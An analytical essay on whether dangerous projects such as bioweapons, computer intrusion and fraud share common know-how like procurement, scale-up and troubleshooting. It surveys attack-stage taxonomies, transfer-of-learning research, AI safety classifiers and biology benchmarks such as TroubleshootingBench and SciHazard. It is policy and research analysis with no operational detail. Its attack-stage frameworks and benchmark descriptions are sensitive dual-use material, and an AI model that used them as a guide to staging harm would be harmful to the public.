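# Procedural knowledge common to many dangerous tasks, and how safety policy should treat it

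## What would it mean for dangerous tasks to share know-how?

Procedural knowledge, or know-how, is knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing facts about it. It matters to safety policy because many dangerous projects seem to involve the same kinds of steps, such as obtaining materials, scaling up from a small trial, hiding the work, and finding out why an attempt failed. A common step is a kind of step that appears in many different tasks, both harmful and harmless. If much of the know-how that dangerous projects need is for common steps, withholding help with those steps might hinder many kinds of attack at once, but it would also hinder a good deal of ordinary work.

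Laboratory cultures, which are populations of cells or microbes grown under controlled conditions, sometimes die or stop growing for no obvious reason. A technician at a vaccine company who has seen this many times will have a sense of which explanations to try first and which results to distrust. The same sense would help an attacker who was trying to grow a pathogen. Some vaccine work even involves the same organism. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent in order to make a live vaccine. Its other example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning that people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends.

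### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) that nobody can acquire know-how just by accumulating facts. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick she can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but may still play badly, because he has to notice which maxim fits the position and how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't solve this, because he would have to apply that one well too, and so on without end.

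Ryle allowed that written rules help people who are still learning, and called them "banisters for toddlers." But a good chef is someone who cooks well, whether or not he can recite a cookbook. "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods," Ryle wrote, and by discipline he meant training through exercises, examples and correction. If he was right, written advice about a common step helps the half-trained most, because an expert doesn't need it and a complete beginner may be unable to apply it.

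Some philosophers reject the distinction, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a problem for this view. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but would still fail a swimming test. Defenders of the factual view often reply that the learner does not yet grasp the fact in a practical way. Critics find that notion obscure, or suspect that it is know-how under another name. For technology, Norström (2015), in *Knowing how, knowing that, knowing technology*, finds strong reasons to keep the two apart, one being that Stanley and Williamson's view has great difficulty explaining how people learn technical skills through training.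 Misuse policy can probably work with either view, since both sides agree that the learner cannot swim yet.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. The classic account is *Tacit Knowing* (1962), by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. People ride bicycles without being able to say how they keep their balance, or while believing an entirely wrong explanation of it. Lists of symptoms in textbooks are useless to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside. Polanyi held that when teaching succeeds, the pupil has discovered by his own effort something the teacher was not able to tell him. He granted that motion studies, which break a skill into its separate movements, put part of the skill into words and can help in training. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, since the learner must still find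 the knack of putting the movements together.

AI developers use the term more loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, describes a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. A question counts as tacit if answering it would require tracking down a paper's author or knowing people in the field. It counts as troubleshooting if only people who have tried the procedure would know the answer. Someone wrote down an answer to every question, so by Polanyi's standard they test rare, unpublished knowledge rather than knowledge that nobody can put into words.

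A model can now have rare knowledge of this kind. For another test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures from their own laboratory work and planted errors in them. They then described the resulting failures and asked what had gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on the 156 questions, while an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of twelve scored 36.4%. Oddly, the model did worse than strong experts on a similar test of well-known published procedures, scoring 41.4% against their 54%. Its refusals account for only a few points of that gap. Neither test includes hands-on work.

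### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "a reusable core of harm" packs together three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim that dangerous tasks share know-how can mean three things. The first, recurrence, is that the same steps appear in many dangerous tasks, which a researcher can check by comparing published descriptions of them. The second, transfer, is that a person who has learned to do a step in one project will do it better in the next. Only evidence about how people learn can settle this. The third is that common steps are bottlenecks, meaning the steps at which most attempts at a task fail. Testing this requires studying actual attempts and why they failed, or running trials with volunteers.

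A case for restricting common steps as a way to stop attacks needs three claims to be at least roughly true: the same steps recur across dangerous tasks, skill at a step transfers from one task to another, and the steps are bottlenecks, meaning that they often decide whether a project succeeds. Each claim needs its own evidence. Novelists and bridge designers both revise their drafts, but skill at revising novels doesn't qualify someone to check a bridge design. Driving skill transfers to almost any job that needs a car, but so many adults can drive that it rarely decides whether a job gets done. And a project may well fail at a step that no other project has. Even if all three claims hold, the case must still show that the benefit of restriction outweighs the loss to everyone else.

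OpenAI has put forward a version of the bottleneck claim for biology. Its GPT-6 card gives as a hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known severe threat is learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". In the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI observed that errors in biological experiments compound, so that a single step with a low success rate can limit a whole project. The arithmetic is simple if each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of finishing is then the product of the chances at each step:

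P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a project has ten steps, nine with a 95% chance of success and one with a 5% chance. The whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. Perfect help with all nine easy steps raises that only to 5%, while help that raises the hard step to 50% raises it to about 32%. The danger therefore depends heavily on which steps a model helps with, and the number of steps it can help with is a poor guide.

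Unlike in this calculation, people working on real projects can repeat a step that failed. A step that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty tries, if money, materials and patience last. Someone who can tell why the last try failed needs fewer tries. Troubleshooting therefore helps with every other step, which obtaining materials does not. This may be part of why OpenAI singles out troubleshooting.

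Which step is hard also depends on who is attempting the task. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno pictures each actor on a ladder below a gate, which is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor. The rungs are what the actor can draw on, such as money, expertise, equipment and staff. A state programme starts with many rungs and a lone novice with few, and AI can supply some of the missing ones, such as troubleshooting. In this model, a claim that common steps are the bottleneck is incomplete unless it specifies the actor.

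The same caution applies to uplift, which means how much better someone does a task with an AI model than with the other tools they already have. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) instead defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. The two measures can differ because a person might become far better at one step with a model's help and still do no harm if a different step stops them.

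### Labels, methods and details

Whether a step counts as common to many tasks depends on how closely we describe it. We can describe a step at roughly three levels, by its label, its general method, or its details for one task. For example, suppose a cook wants to turn a lentil soup from her kitchen into a factory product.

The label for her task, "make more of it", applies just as well to soup, paint and bicycles, so she learns almost nothing from it.

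The general method for scaling up a recipe accounts for the fact that some things grow in proportion to the batch and others do not. A pot ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds a thousand times as much soup but has only a hundred times the surface, so each litre has a tenth of the surface through which to gain or lose heat. Soup that cooled quickly in a kitchen will therefore cool much more slowly in a factory, and a sensible cook tries a medium-sized batch before buying the big kettle. Knowing this helps anyone who makes soup, sauce or jam in bulk, but it isn't enough to make a good lentil soup.

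Other know-how is specific to one recipe in one kettle, such as when to add the salt, how long to stir, and what the soup should look like when it is done. A worker on that production line could follow it tomorrow, but a jam factory could use hardly any of it.

Political scientists face this trade-off when they compare countries. Peter Mair (2008), drawing on Giovanni Sartori's "ladder of abstraction", explains that scholars who want a concept to cover more cases have to make it more abstract. If they apply it more widely without doing so, they stretch it beyond sensible limits.

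Arguments about a shared core of harm can go wrong by confusing levels of description. Broad labels such as "obtaining materials" recur almost automatically, because any project that uses physical things, harmful or not, has to obtain them. The details of how each task is done almost never recur. Shared labels are therefore weak evidence for conclusions about details, and a critic who shows that the details differ has not shown that nothing is shared. The claim is worth arguing about at the level of the general method, where the answer is not obvious in advance.

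Two tasks can also seem to share a bottleneck when they share only the name of a step. Building a nuclear weapon and baking a cake both require obtaining materials. But as CSIS notes, a model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. Those items are what make the step hard for a weapon, and skill at buying other things may do little to help someone get them.

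### Why a general-purpose model raises the question

Know-how used to be spread over many people. A buyer knew about suppliers, a process engineer about larger batches, and a technician about failed experiments, and each could usually see who was asking and why. Now anyone with an account can ask one AI model about all of these, in every field. Anthropic has written, about biology, that language models can develop a breadth of knowledge across subdisciplines that human experts struggle to match. Their knowledge also extends to other fields.

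Developers already use safety classifiers to filter some of what their models will do. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks or redirects those that match its rules. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models. When a classifier flags a request, the system usually sends it to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called a fallback. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or redirects.

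Anthropic accepted many of these when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it narrowed the rules, and in its own tests biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Rules like these go by subject, but a question about a common step may not reveal one. Someone who asks why a process works in small batches and fails in large ones, without naming the product, may be making soup, medicine or something dangerous. The person's purpose is seldom clear either. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times, September 2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people do not announce that they want a weapon. The company could not tell whether the research it had stopped was legitimate, and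 it chose caution because missing a real plot could do so much harm. In those cases, though, it could at least see that the work was biology that might help someone make a weapon.

Applying the same caution to every question about purchasing or failed experiments would affect far more people. How many of them would be innocent depends on the base rate, the share of requests of that kind that come from people who intend harm. A developer could answer everyone, or widen its classifiers to cover common steps and accept more false positives. It could also reserve some help for trusted access, which gives vetted people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions. Answering by default is also a decision, even if nobody at the company deliberately made it. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, has to decide before release because it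 cannot later add a classifier to copies on other people's machines.

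## Which steps recur in published accounts of dangerous tasks?

Researchers have divided biological attacks, computer intrusions, frauds and street crimes into stages, and the lists look rather alike. Most begin with planning and acquiring what is needed, and most end with an act against a victim. Some of this resemblance comes from the purposes for which researchers drew up the lists and from their copying one another, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that the same steps recur.

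### Who drew up the stages, and why

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides biological threat creation into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI tested whether people with GPT-4 could find better information about biological threats than people with only the internet, and found at most a mild improvement. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote one research task for each stage, which let graders use fixed marking schemes and see where the model helped. To avoid teaching participants anything dangerous, the specialists based each task on a different process and biological agent, so nobody followed a single project from beginning to end and the stages served mainly to organize the test.

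OpenAI used the same five stages for the written biology questions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for two open-weight models. Gryphon Scientific helped design those questions too, so they add no independent support.

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), written for officials who decide where to intervene, describes a planning and design phase followed by a physical phase. The first contains an initial idea, research planning and funding. The second contains acquiring materials, physical handling, and release or exposure. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this scheme to a deliberate attack and to an accident in a legitimate laboratory. The attacker's "ideation" corresponds to the scientist's "hypothesis generation", and the two look for much of the same information because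 the underlying science is the same. The scheme is therefore better evidence that harmful and harmless biology share steps than that biological attacks share steps with other kinds of attack.

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has the widest coverage, with twelve disciplines. It is a set of test questions from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for measuring how much dangerous help AI models give. For the seven disciplines that deal with physical things, such as chemistry and medicine, the researchers took 1,548 controlled substances from regulations and had language models name three technical bottlenecks for each. They then combined substances and bottlenecks with four stages: acquisition and substitution, optimization and scale-up, stabilization and storage, and delivery and dissemination. This gives 18,576 possible combinations, but the finished set has only 2,400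 harmful questions, along with 600 harmless ones. For the other five disciplines, which include economics and law, they started from destructive scenarios and used a different set of four stages.

This is a sensible way to write varied questions. But it pairs a substance with all four stages whether or not anyone who misused that substance ever went through them, so SciHazard can't tell us how often the stages occur. Nor does its scoring. Li and colleagues give each answer a score of

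S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

where H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5, and R is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it did not. E is how usable the answer is as instructions, and N is how much it adds to what people can already find or piece together, each from 1 to 4. An answer to a question of severity 4 that rates 3 for usability and 1 for novelty scores 2. The stage is not a term in the formula.

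Computer security has older models of how attacks proceed. Engineers at the defence company Lockheed Martin published the cyber kill chain in 2011, with seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They argued that an intruder has to complete all seven, so a defender can stop an attempt by blocking any one. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' tactics (their immediate goals) and techniques (how they reach those goals).

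MITRE now has a similar catalogue for fraud. Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) wrote *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* to give banks' fraud and security teams a shared vocabulary, since each usually sees only part of an incident. They list seven tactics: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, defense evasion, positioning, execution and monetization. They warn that tactics are not phases and that an incident need not include all of them.

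The criminologist Derek Cornish came closest to a single list of steps when he proposed a "universal script" for crime in 1994. It runs from preparation and entry, through several preconditions and the "doing", to exit. He wanted people who work on crime prevention to see chances to intervene before and after the theft or assault, as well as during it. The universal script was the most abstract level of his scheme, and scripts for particular offences, such as mugging on the subway, were the most specific. He expected the practical detail about prevention to come from the more specific scripts.

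### The stages side by side

Sorting these stages under five common headings takes some forcing, and other people might fill a few of the cells differently.

| Domain and model | Procurement | Production and scale-up | Concealment | Troubleshooting | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI | Acquisition | Magnification; formulation | No stage | No stage | Release |
| Biology, Batalis | Acquire materials | Physical handling | No stage | No stage | Release and exposure |
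| Physical substances, Li and colleagues | Acquisition and substitution | Optimization and scale-up; stabilization and storage | No stage | No stage | Delivery and dissemination |
| Non-material fields, Li and colleagues | No stage (nearest: reconnaissance and access) | Weaponization and strategy design | Evasion and persistence | No stage | Execution and amplification |
| Computer intrusion, cyber kill chain | No stage | Weaponization | No stage | No stage | Delivery |
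| Computer intrusion, MITRE ATT&CK | Resource development | No stage (part of resource development) | Stealth; defense impairment | No stage | Initial access; impact |
| Online bank fraud, Bergeron and colleagues | Resource development | No stage (part of resource development) | Defense evasion | No stage | Execution |
| Crime in general, Cornish | Preparation | No stage | No stage (nearest: exit) | No stage | Doing |

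Procurement is the second most widely covered step, after delivery. Production is a separate stage mainly where there is a physical product. Concealment is a stage in several of the digital lists but in none of the biological ones, which may only be because the biologists were focused on the science. Li and colleagues mention avoiding security screening in their track for physical substances, but as an example of a bottleneck rather than a stage.

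The columns also hide some differences. The fraud catalogue lists turning stolen assets into usable money as a separate tactic, but the table omits it because releasing a pathogen doesn't require it. "Delivery" in the kill chain means getting a tool into the victim's system, and four more phases follow it, whereas in biology delivery comes near the end.

### The empty column

Troubleshooting is not a stage in any of these models, though it must happen in most of the projects they describe. Batalis notes that research often involves troubleshooting and that real steps backtrack, repeat and change order, but she left this out of her diagrams to keep them simple. A diagram that showed every possible return to an earlier step would be accurate but of little use to an official.

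Some of the know-how appears in the scoring instead. In OpenAI's trial, graders gave a mark at every stage for including the tacit information needed to carry out its key steps. Li and colleagues judge usability with a ten-item checklist that covers what the task requires, what to do, and how to confirm that it worked. They cap the rating at a low level if an answer misses an item that the whole procedure depends on, but not if it misses one about confirming success. That seems lenient, since a person who can't tell whether a step has worked will struggle to know what to do next.

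The fraud catalogue leaves out troubleshooting for a different reason. Bergeron and colleagues include a technique only if the bank can see its effects during the incident, and a fraudster working out why an earlier attempt failed may leave nothing for the bank to see. Suneel Sundar, who directs research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, thinks defenders can learn more by studying sequences of actions. Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, says that sequences reveal, among other things, how attackers "recover from failure". Troubleshooting is probably the step most likely to occur in every kind of project, but someone who only compared lists of stages would miss it.

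### Counting instead of listing

A list of steps doesn't show how often each one occurs or how much depends on it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* is a rare attempt to quantify both. No organisation can defend against everything in ATT&CK, so the Center ranks techniques by prevalence, by whether they are choke points, and by how much a defender can do about them.

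The Center explains its arithmetic in *Top Attack Technique Methodology*. Prevalence is a count of sightings in which recent ones matter more:

prevalence = w(a₁) + w(a₂) + … + w(aₙ)

Here a is the age of each sighting and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 for sightings up to a chosen age and then falls to a chosen minimum. According to Microsoft, the data covered 1.1 million encounters and 184 techniques from April 2019 to July 2021.

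A few techniques were so much more common than the others that, on an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, they would have scored near 1 and nearly all the rest near 0. The Center therefore chooses a cut-off, for example the 90th percentile, and gives every technique above it a score of 1. At that cut-off, roughly the top 18 of the 184 techniques score the same. This helps a defender compare the remaining techniques, but it hides how lopsided the data are. Red Canary, a security company, also finds that a relatively small number of techniques appear in a disproportionate share of its detections.

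For choke points, analysts read threat reports and counted how many techniques lead into a given technique and how many follow from it. They converted each count to a value between 0 and 1, using a lower cut-off below which a count earns nothing and an upper one above which more makes no difference. The score is a weighted average:

choke point = w_b × u(before) + w_a × u(after)

Suppose six techniques lead into the one in question and twelve follow from it, the weights are equal, and the cut-offs are two and ten. Six is halfway between the cut-offs and earns 0.5, while twelve earns the full 1, so the score is 0.75. (These numbers are invented.)

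Before counting, the analysts assumed as a baseline that techniques for reconnaissance and resource development have no techniques before them and at least one after, and that techniques for final impact have at least one before them and none after. If nobody then finds a predecessor for a procurement technique, it can't score above 0.5 with equal weights, however many later steps depend on it. Yet cutting off an attacker's supplies would prevent every later step. A low choke-point score for procurement is therefore partly a result of the method, and is weak evidence of whether controlling procurement works.

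Blocking a choke point in this sense may barely delay an attacker who can use another technique instead. The count of neighbouring techniques does not measure whether the attacker has a substitute, how hard a technique is, or how often it fails. The Center also calls its method "highly subjective".

The Center's last component, actionability, is a weighted count of the publicly available ways to detect a technique and guard against it. Detections beyond the first 100 and safeguards beyond the first 55 do not raise the score. A technique that nobody knows how to stop therefore ranks lower. This is reasonable for a security team with a limited budget, but it means that the combined ranking does not show how common or how critical the techniques are.

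Measured prevalence also depends on who is observing. The Center could not always tell whether a technique had become more common or its contributors had got better at spotting it. The research firm Cyentia (2023) compared 22 public sources of such statistics and found that they differ greatly in coverage, in what they measure and in how they report it. When something unexpected enters Red Canary's top ranks, it is almost always because the company has started monitoring a new kind of technology.

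The Center planned to renew the scoring in 2026. Sundar's description of the plan lists actionability and prevalence as components, with prevalence this time drawn from security companies' public reports. It does not mention choke points.

Despite its faults, this count is much better evidence of recurrence than a list, because it could have shown that a technique was rare. But it covers only computer intrusions. A similar count would hardly be possible for biological attacks, because so few people have attempted them.

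### Is acquisition the same thing everywhere?

Acquisition is a fair test of whether the models share more than words. For Batalis, it means getting equipment, laboratory supplies and biological materials. In the fraud catalogue, resource development means creating, buying or stealing infrastructure, accounts and capabilities. Both steps involve getting what you need, but it is hard to think of a general method that covers both and goes beyond everyday knowledge of how to buy things. The first requires physical goods that someone must ship and store, some of them under government control, while the second mostly requires things that exist on computers, which the person may be able to make.

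Biology and fraud have more in common on the seller's side. Batalis describes checks on whether customers are who they say they are, have the right credentials, and have a valid need for what they want. American banks must by law check their customers too, and people in both fields call this "know your customer". Any content that acquisition shares across the two fields is probably in the dealings between a customer and someone who has to decide whether to trust them. That is much narrower than "acquisition", and it would be absent wherever the supplier asks no questions.

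Computer intrusion and online fraud are closer to each other, and they share some methods. When a technique already exists in ATT&CK, Bergeron and colleagues keep its ATT&CK identifier in their fraud catalogue, so a fraud analyst and a security analyst can be looking at the same entry. Some overlap was inevitable, though, because they required every incident in the catalogue to include a cyber technique, which excludes a forged cheque passed over a counter.

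The shared tactic names are less reliable than the shared techniques. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) say in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* that they modified the definitions of familiar tactics to suit fraud. "Execution" means running malicious code in ATT&CK, but in the fraud catalogue it also includes starting a fraudulent payment, which a person can do without malicious code. Mair warned political scientists about stretching concepts in this way.

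### Do the analysts put the likeness there?

Stage models may resemble one another because analysts designed them to. In SciHazard, the clearest case, Li and colleagues say they gave the non-material disciplines four stages "to maintain isomorphism" with the physical ones, meaning to keep the same structure. But the two tracks match mostly in the number of stages. The last stage is delivery for a physical substance, and evading detection and persisting in the non-material track.

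MITRE's own revisions also support the sceptic. When MITRE announced the fraud catalogue on 9 April 2026, the tactics taken from ATT&CK included defense evasion. On 28 April, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), a new version of ATT&CK replaced that tactic with two, stealth and defense impairment. The way criminals work presumably did not change in those nineteen days. Cornish, moreover, took the idea of a script from cognitive scientists whose stock example was a meal in a restaurant. A scheme of preparing, entering, doing and leaving fits dinner as well as robbery, so we learn very little about crime from finding that it fits many crimes.

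Defenders reply that the models work. Dan Stiving, a head of cybercrime and fraud intelligence who helped build the fraud catalogue, writes in a foreword that the work showed "common attack paths" across institutions of different sizes and structures. Bergeron and colleagues also combined material from four earlier frameworks, which came from a financial industry group, a retail federation, a security company and a payments company. That would have been difficult if fraud did not follow regular patterns. In biology, Batalis finds that some safeguards, such as controls on certain materials, apply to both deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents.

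This reply supports recurrence within fraud, between fraud and computer intrusion, and between dangerous and ordinary biology, but it doesn't address any method that biology shares with fraud. The same intervention point can also work against tasks that require different know-how, just as a locked door keeps out both burglars and arsonists even if they have no skills in common.

Better evidence would come from analysts in different fields who had not seen each other's lists. Researchers could give them detailed case histories without stage names and see whether they divided the cases at the same points and described the same methods in each part. Until someone does this, the broad labels should have little influence on what an AI model may help with.

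## Does skill at a step carry over from one task to another?

Even when the same step recurs in many projects, practice at it in one may not make someone better at it in another. For example, experience scaling up one process may or may not help someone scale up a different one. Psychologists have studied this kind of transfer for more than a century and have often found less of it than teachers hoped.

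### From identical elements to shared rules

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments on whether practice at one task improves performance at another. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses they had improved a good deal. Thorndike and Woodworth then tested them on other shapes of similar size. All but one person had improved less on these shapes than on rectangles like those they had practised with.

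Skill could differ even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, that difference alone could be luck. But in four of the six sets of guesses that Thorndike and Woodworth analysed, such differences were too large and frequent for chance to explain.

They concluded that practice at one task improves performance at another only where the two have identical elements. Improving one mental ability, they wrote, need not improve others "commonly called by the same name", and could even harm them. They were referring to terms like "attention" and "accuracy", but the warning applies equally to "procurement" and "troubleshooting".

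The person who didn't fit the pattern had learned something more general. This person had noticed a tendency to guess too low and habitually added a little, which works for triangles as well as rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth counted this habit as an identical element. They also acknowledged as a limitation that they measured only how well people did on the second task, not how fast they could then learn it. Practice might leave someone no better at a new task at first but quicker to improve, which could matter more in a project that lasts for months.

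A weakness of the theory was that it was hard to say what counted as an element. If judging an area of 41 square centimetres and judging one of 42 are different abilities, it is hard to explain how anyone learns anything of general use. Mark Singley and John Anderson offered a more precise answer in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989). They defined elements as rules that pair a condition with an action, such as "if you want to delete a line and you know its number, type the delete command and the number." Two tasks share skill to the extent that they use the same rules. In their experiments, people who had learned one text-editing program learned a second much faster when both required the same decisions, even if the commands were different.

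In its simplest form, the theory predicts how much of a new task a learner has already mastered:

share already learned = rules common to both tasks / rules the new task needs

Suppose running a commercial bakery takes 200 rules, baking bread at home takes 50, and 40 of these are the same. (The numbers are invented.) The professional knows 80% of the rules for baking at home, while the home baker knows only 20% of the rules for running a bakery. Transfer can therefore be much stronger in one direction than in the other. But this calculation treats all rules as equally hard to learn, and the missing ones may well be the hardest.

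Rules also differ in how general they are. "Change one thing at a time" applies to any process that has gone wrong, but a person who follows it still has to know which things can be changed and which to try first. That knowledge usually comes from rules that apply in far fewer situations.

Hoffman and Feltovich (2010), in *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention*, a review for the US Air Force, conclude that skills are often difficult to transfer to new situations. Transfer becomes easier if people practise on varied problems, spread the practice over time, and get feedback that analyses their errors. A technician who has worked on many systems under a good supervisor should therefore carry more skill over to the next job than someone who has worked alone on one system. Most people who attempt something secret and illegal would get little varied practice or feedback.

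### Teaching people to find faults

Troubleshooting is a good test case because it has a general method that people can write down and teach. Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000), in *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training*, set out to improve the training of novice technicians. In two studies, they observed people troubleshooting in realistic settings. They used these observations and earlier research to develop a two-part method called structured troubleshooting.

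One part of troubleshooting is a strategy that is the same for any equipment. The technician states the problem, lists possible causes, tests them, makes a repair and checks that it worked. The other part is a breakdown of the particular system into its functions, at several levels of detail. For a radio, the top level might be the power supply, tuner, amplifier and loudspeaker. The technician works out which of these has failed before examining the components inside it.

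Technicians trained this way solved twice as many malfunctions as those trained traditionally, and solved them faster. A related conference paper, *Structured Troubleshooting*, adds that instructors could shorten the traditional training by 33% without loss in performance.

The trainees learned the general strategy together with the other part of the training, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It compared two ways of teaching, so it also doesn't show that a technician who had learned to repair one system could repair a different one.

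Two other studies from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, suggest that knowledge of the system matters a great deal. *Training of systematic diagnosis* describes naval maintenance novices who had trouble recalling relevant knowledge when they needed it and keeping track of where they were in a diagnosis. The researchers built a computer guide to help with strategy, but it was not effective. They thought the novices might have lacked the basic skills the strategy relied on.

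*Individual differences and the effects of an information aid* reports an experiment in which engineers from the control centres of Dutch frigates tried to solve unfamiliar faults. The number of faults an engineer solved had a correlation of 0.85 with how much he or she knew about the system, so differences in system knowledge could account statistically for about 72% (0.85 squared) of the differences in success. Part of this may reflect general ability, since formal education also had an effect. In a second experiment, the engineers solved substantially more problems when they had a simple help facility that made up for missing system knowledge, which is better evidence that a lack of this knowledge had been limiting their performance.

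So a good deal of the gain from structured troubleshooting probably depended on knowing the system, but these trials can't show what percentage. To measure it, researchers would have to teach some people the strategy, some the system, some both and some neither, and then test them all on equipment they had never seen.

### What young offenders learn from one another

Evidence about criminals is harder to get, because researchers can't give them practice problems. Researchers can instead study prisons, where people with different criminal records spend months together. *Building criminal capital behind bars* (Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen, 2009) follows more than 8,000 young people who had served time in 169 juvenile facilities in Florida. It tests whether the records of a person's fellow inmates affected which crimes that person committed after release.

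Courts do not assign young offenders to facilities at random, so a facility full of burglars may simply be in a place with a lot of burglary. Bayer and colleagues therefore compared people who had been in the same facility at different times, as the mix of inmates changed with arrivals and releases. For each type of crime they estimated, in simplified form:

chance of reoffending with that crime = β₁ × E × P + β₀ × (1 − E) × P + other factors

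P is how much experience the person's peers had with the crime. E is 1 if the person had already committed it and 0 if not. β₁ therefore measures the influence of peers on people who had already committed that crime, and β₀ measures it for people who had not.

Bayer and colleagues found that peers clearly influenced inmates' offending for burglary, petty larceny, drug offences, aggravated assault and felony sex offences, but mainly among inmates who already had experience of the same crime. This effect is narrower than we would expect if inmates mainly passed on general criminal skill, since time spent among burglars should then make newcomers more likely to take up burglary, and probably other crimes as well. The finding fits Ryle's view that written rules help the half-trained most, though here the advice came from other people.

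It is less certain that this was skill at all. Aggravated assault takes little technique, so its presence on the list suggests that inmates also affected one another's attitudes or motives. In non-residential programmes, the results were consistent with young people from the same area forming networks. The data also cover only people who were caught. Someone who learned from other inmates how to avoid arrest would look rehabilitated in the records, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether skill at concealment carries over.

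### Technique and cunning

The political scientist Michael Kenney divides what criminals and militants know into two kinds, which he calls by the Greek words techne and mētis. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that people can put into a manual and teach as general rules. Mētis, often translated as cunning, is practical knowledge that people gain from experience and adapt to the situation. In *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), Kenney applied the distinction to Colombian drug traffickers, who learned much of their trade on the job and from experienced colleagues.

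Kenney (2010) argues in *Beyond the Internet* that the internet cannot replace training camps for Islamist militants, because they need both techne and mētis and the internet spreads only techne well. Many officials and journalists had thought it could replace the camps.

Techne is easier to carry into a new project because it is abstract, but completing the project usually also takes mētis. Much of mētis is about particular places, partners and opponents, and a smuggler who changes countries has to learn most of that again. Some mētis may carry over, such as a feel for when a partner is lying, but Kenney compared ways of learning one trade and did not follow people who switched from one kind of crime to another.

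His argument about the internet's limits also concerned manuals and videos, which can't respond when a reader's attempt fails. An AI model still can't provide months of supervised practice, but it can respond to a failed attempt, which makes the distinction between techne and mētis less sharp than it was in 2010.

### Weapons know-how stays with teams

The best-known argument that dangerous know-how is hard to pass on comes from a 1995 study of nuclear weapons designers by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They argued that physics was only part of what the designers knew. If the rest consisted of personal skills and judgement, it could be lost when the designers retired without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. Most people assume that humanity cannot forget how to make these weapons because the physics is in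 textbooks.

Part of their evidence, which they described in an article for The Independent, was how badly the Manhattan Project's physicists misjudged the work of designing the first bomb. The physicists expected the difficulty to lie in producing the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

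If people lost the skill of designing nuclear weapons, they would have to do much of the learning again and could not get it all from documents. The bolder claim, that the weapons would have been uninvented, is open to objection. People would still know that such weapons were possible and would have much better computers than the designers of the 1940s, so they might well reinvent them faster than they were first invented.

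Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes a similar case about biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she examined past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union. She found that having the right information and experts was not enough for success, which also depended on intangible factors such as how managers organised the work and whether colleagues could learn from one another. Secrecy hindered programmes by keeping apart people who needed to talk.

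The Soviet programme directly tests whether know-how transfers, because its managers moved work from established sites to a new one. The new site had written procedures, money and full state support, but by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account it still needed specialists from the older sites to come and adapt the procedures to local conditions. If know-how did not pass easily between sites in the same programme, even with everyone trying to help, it is unlikely to pass easily between strangers working on different projects.

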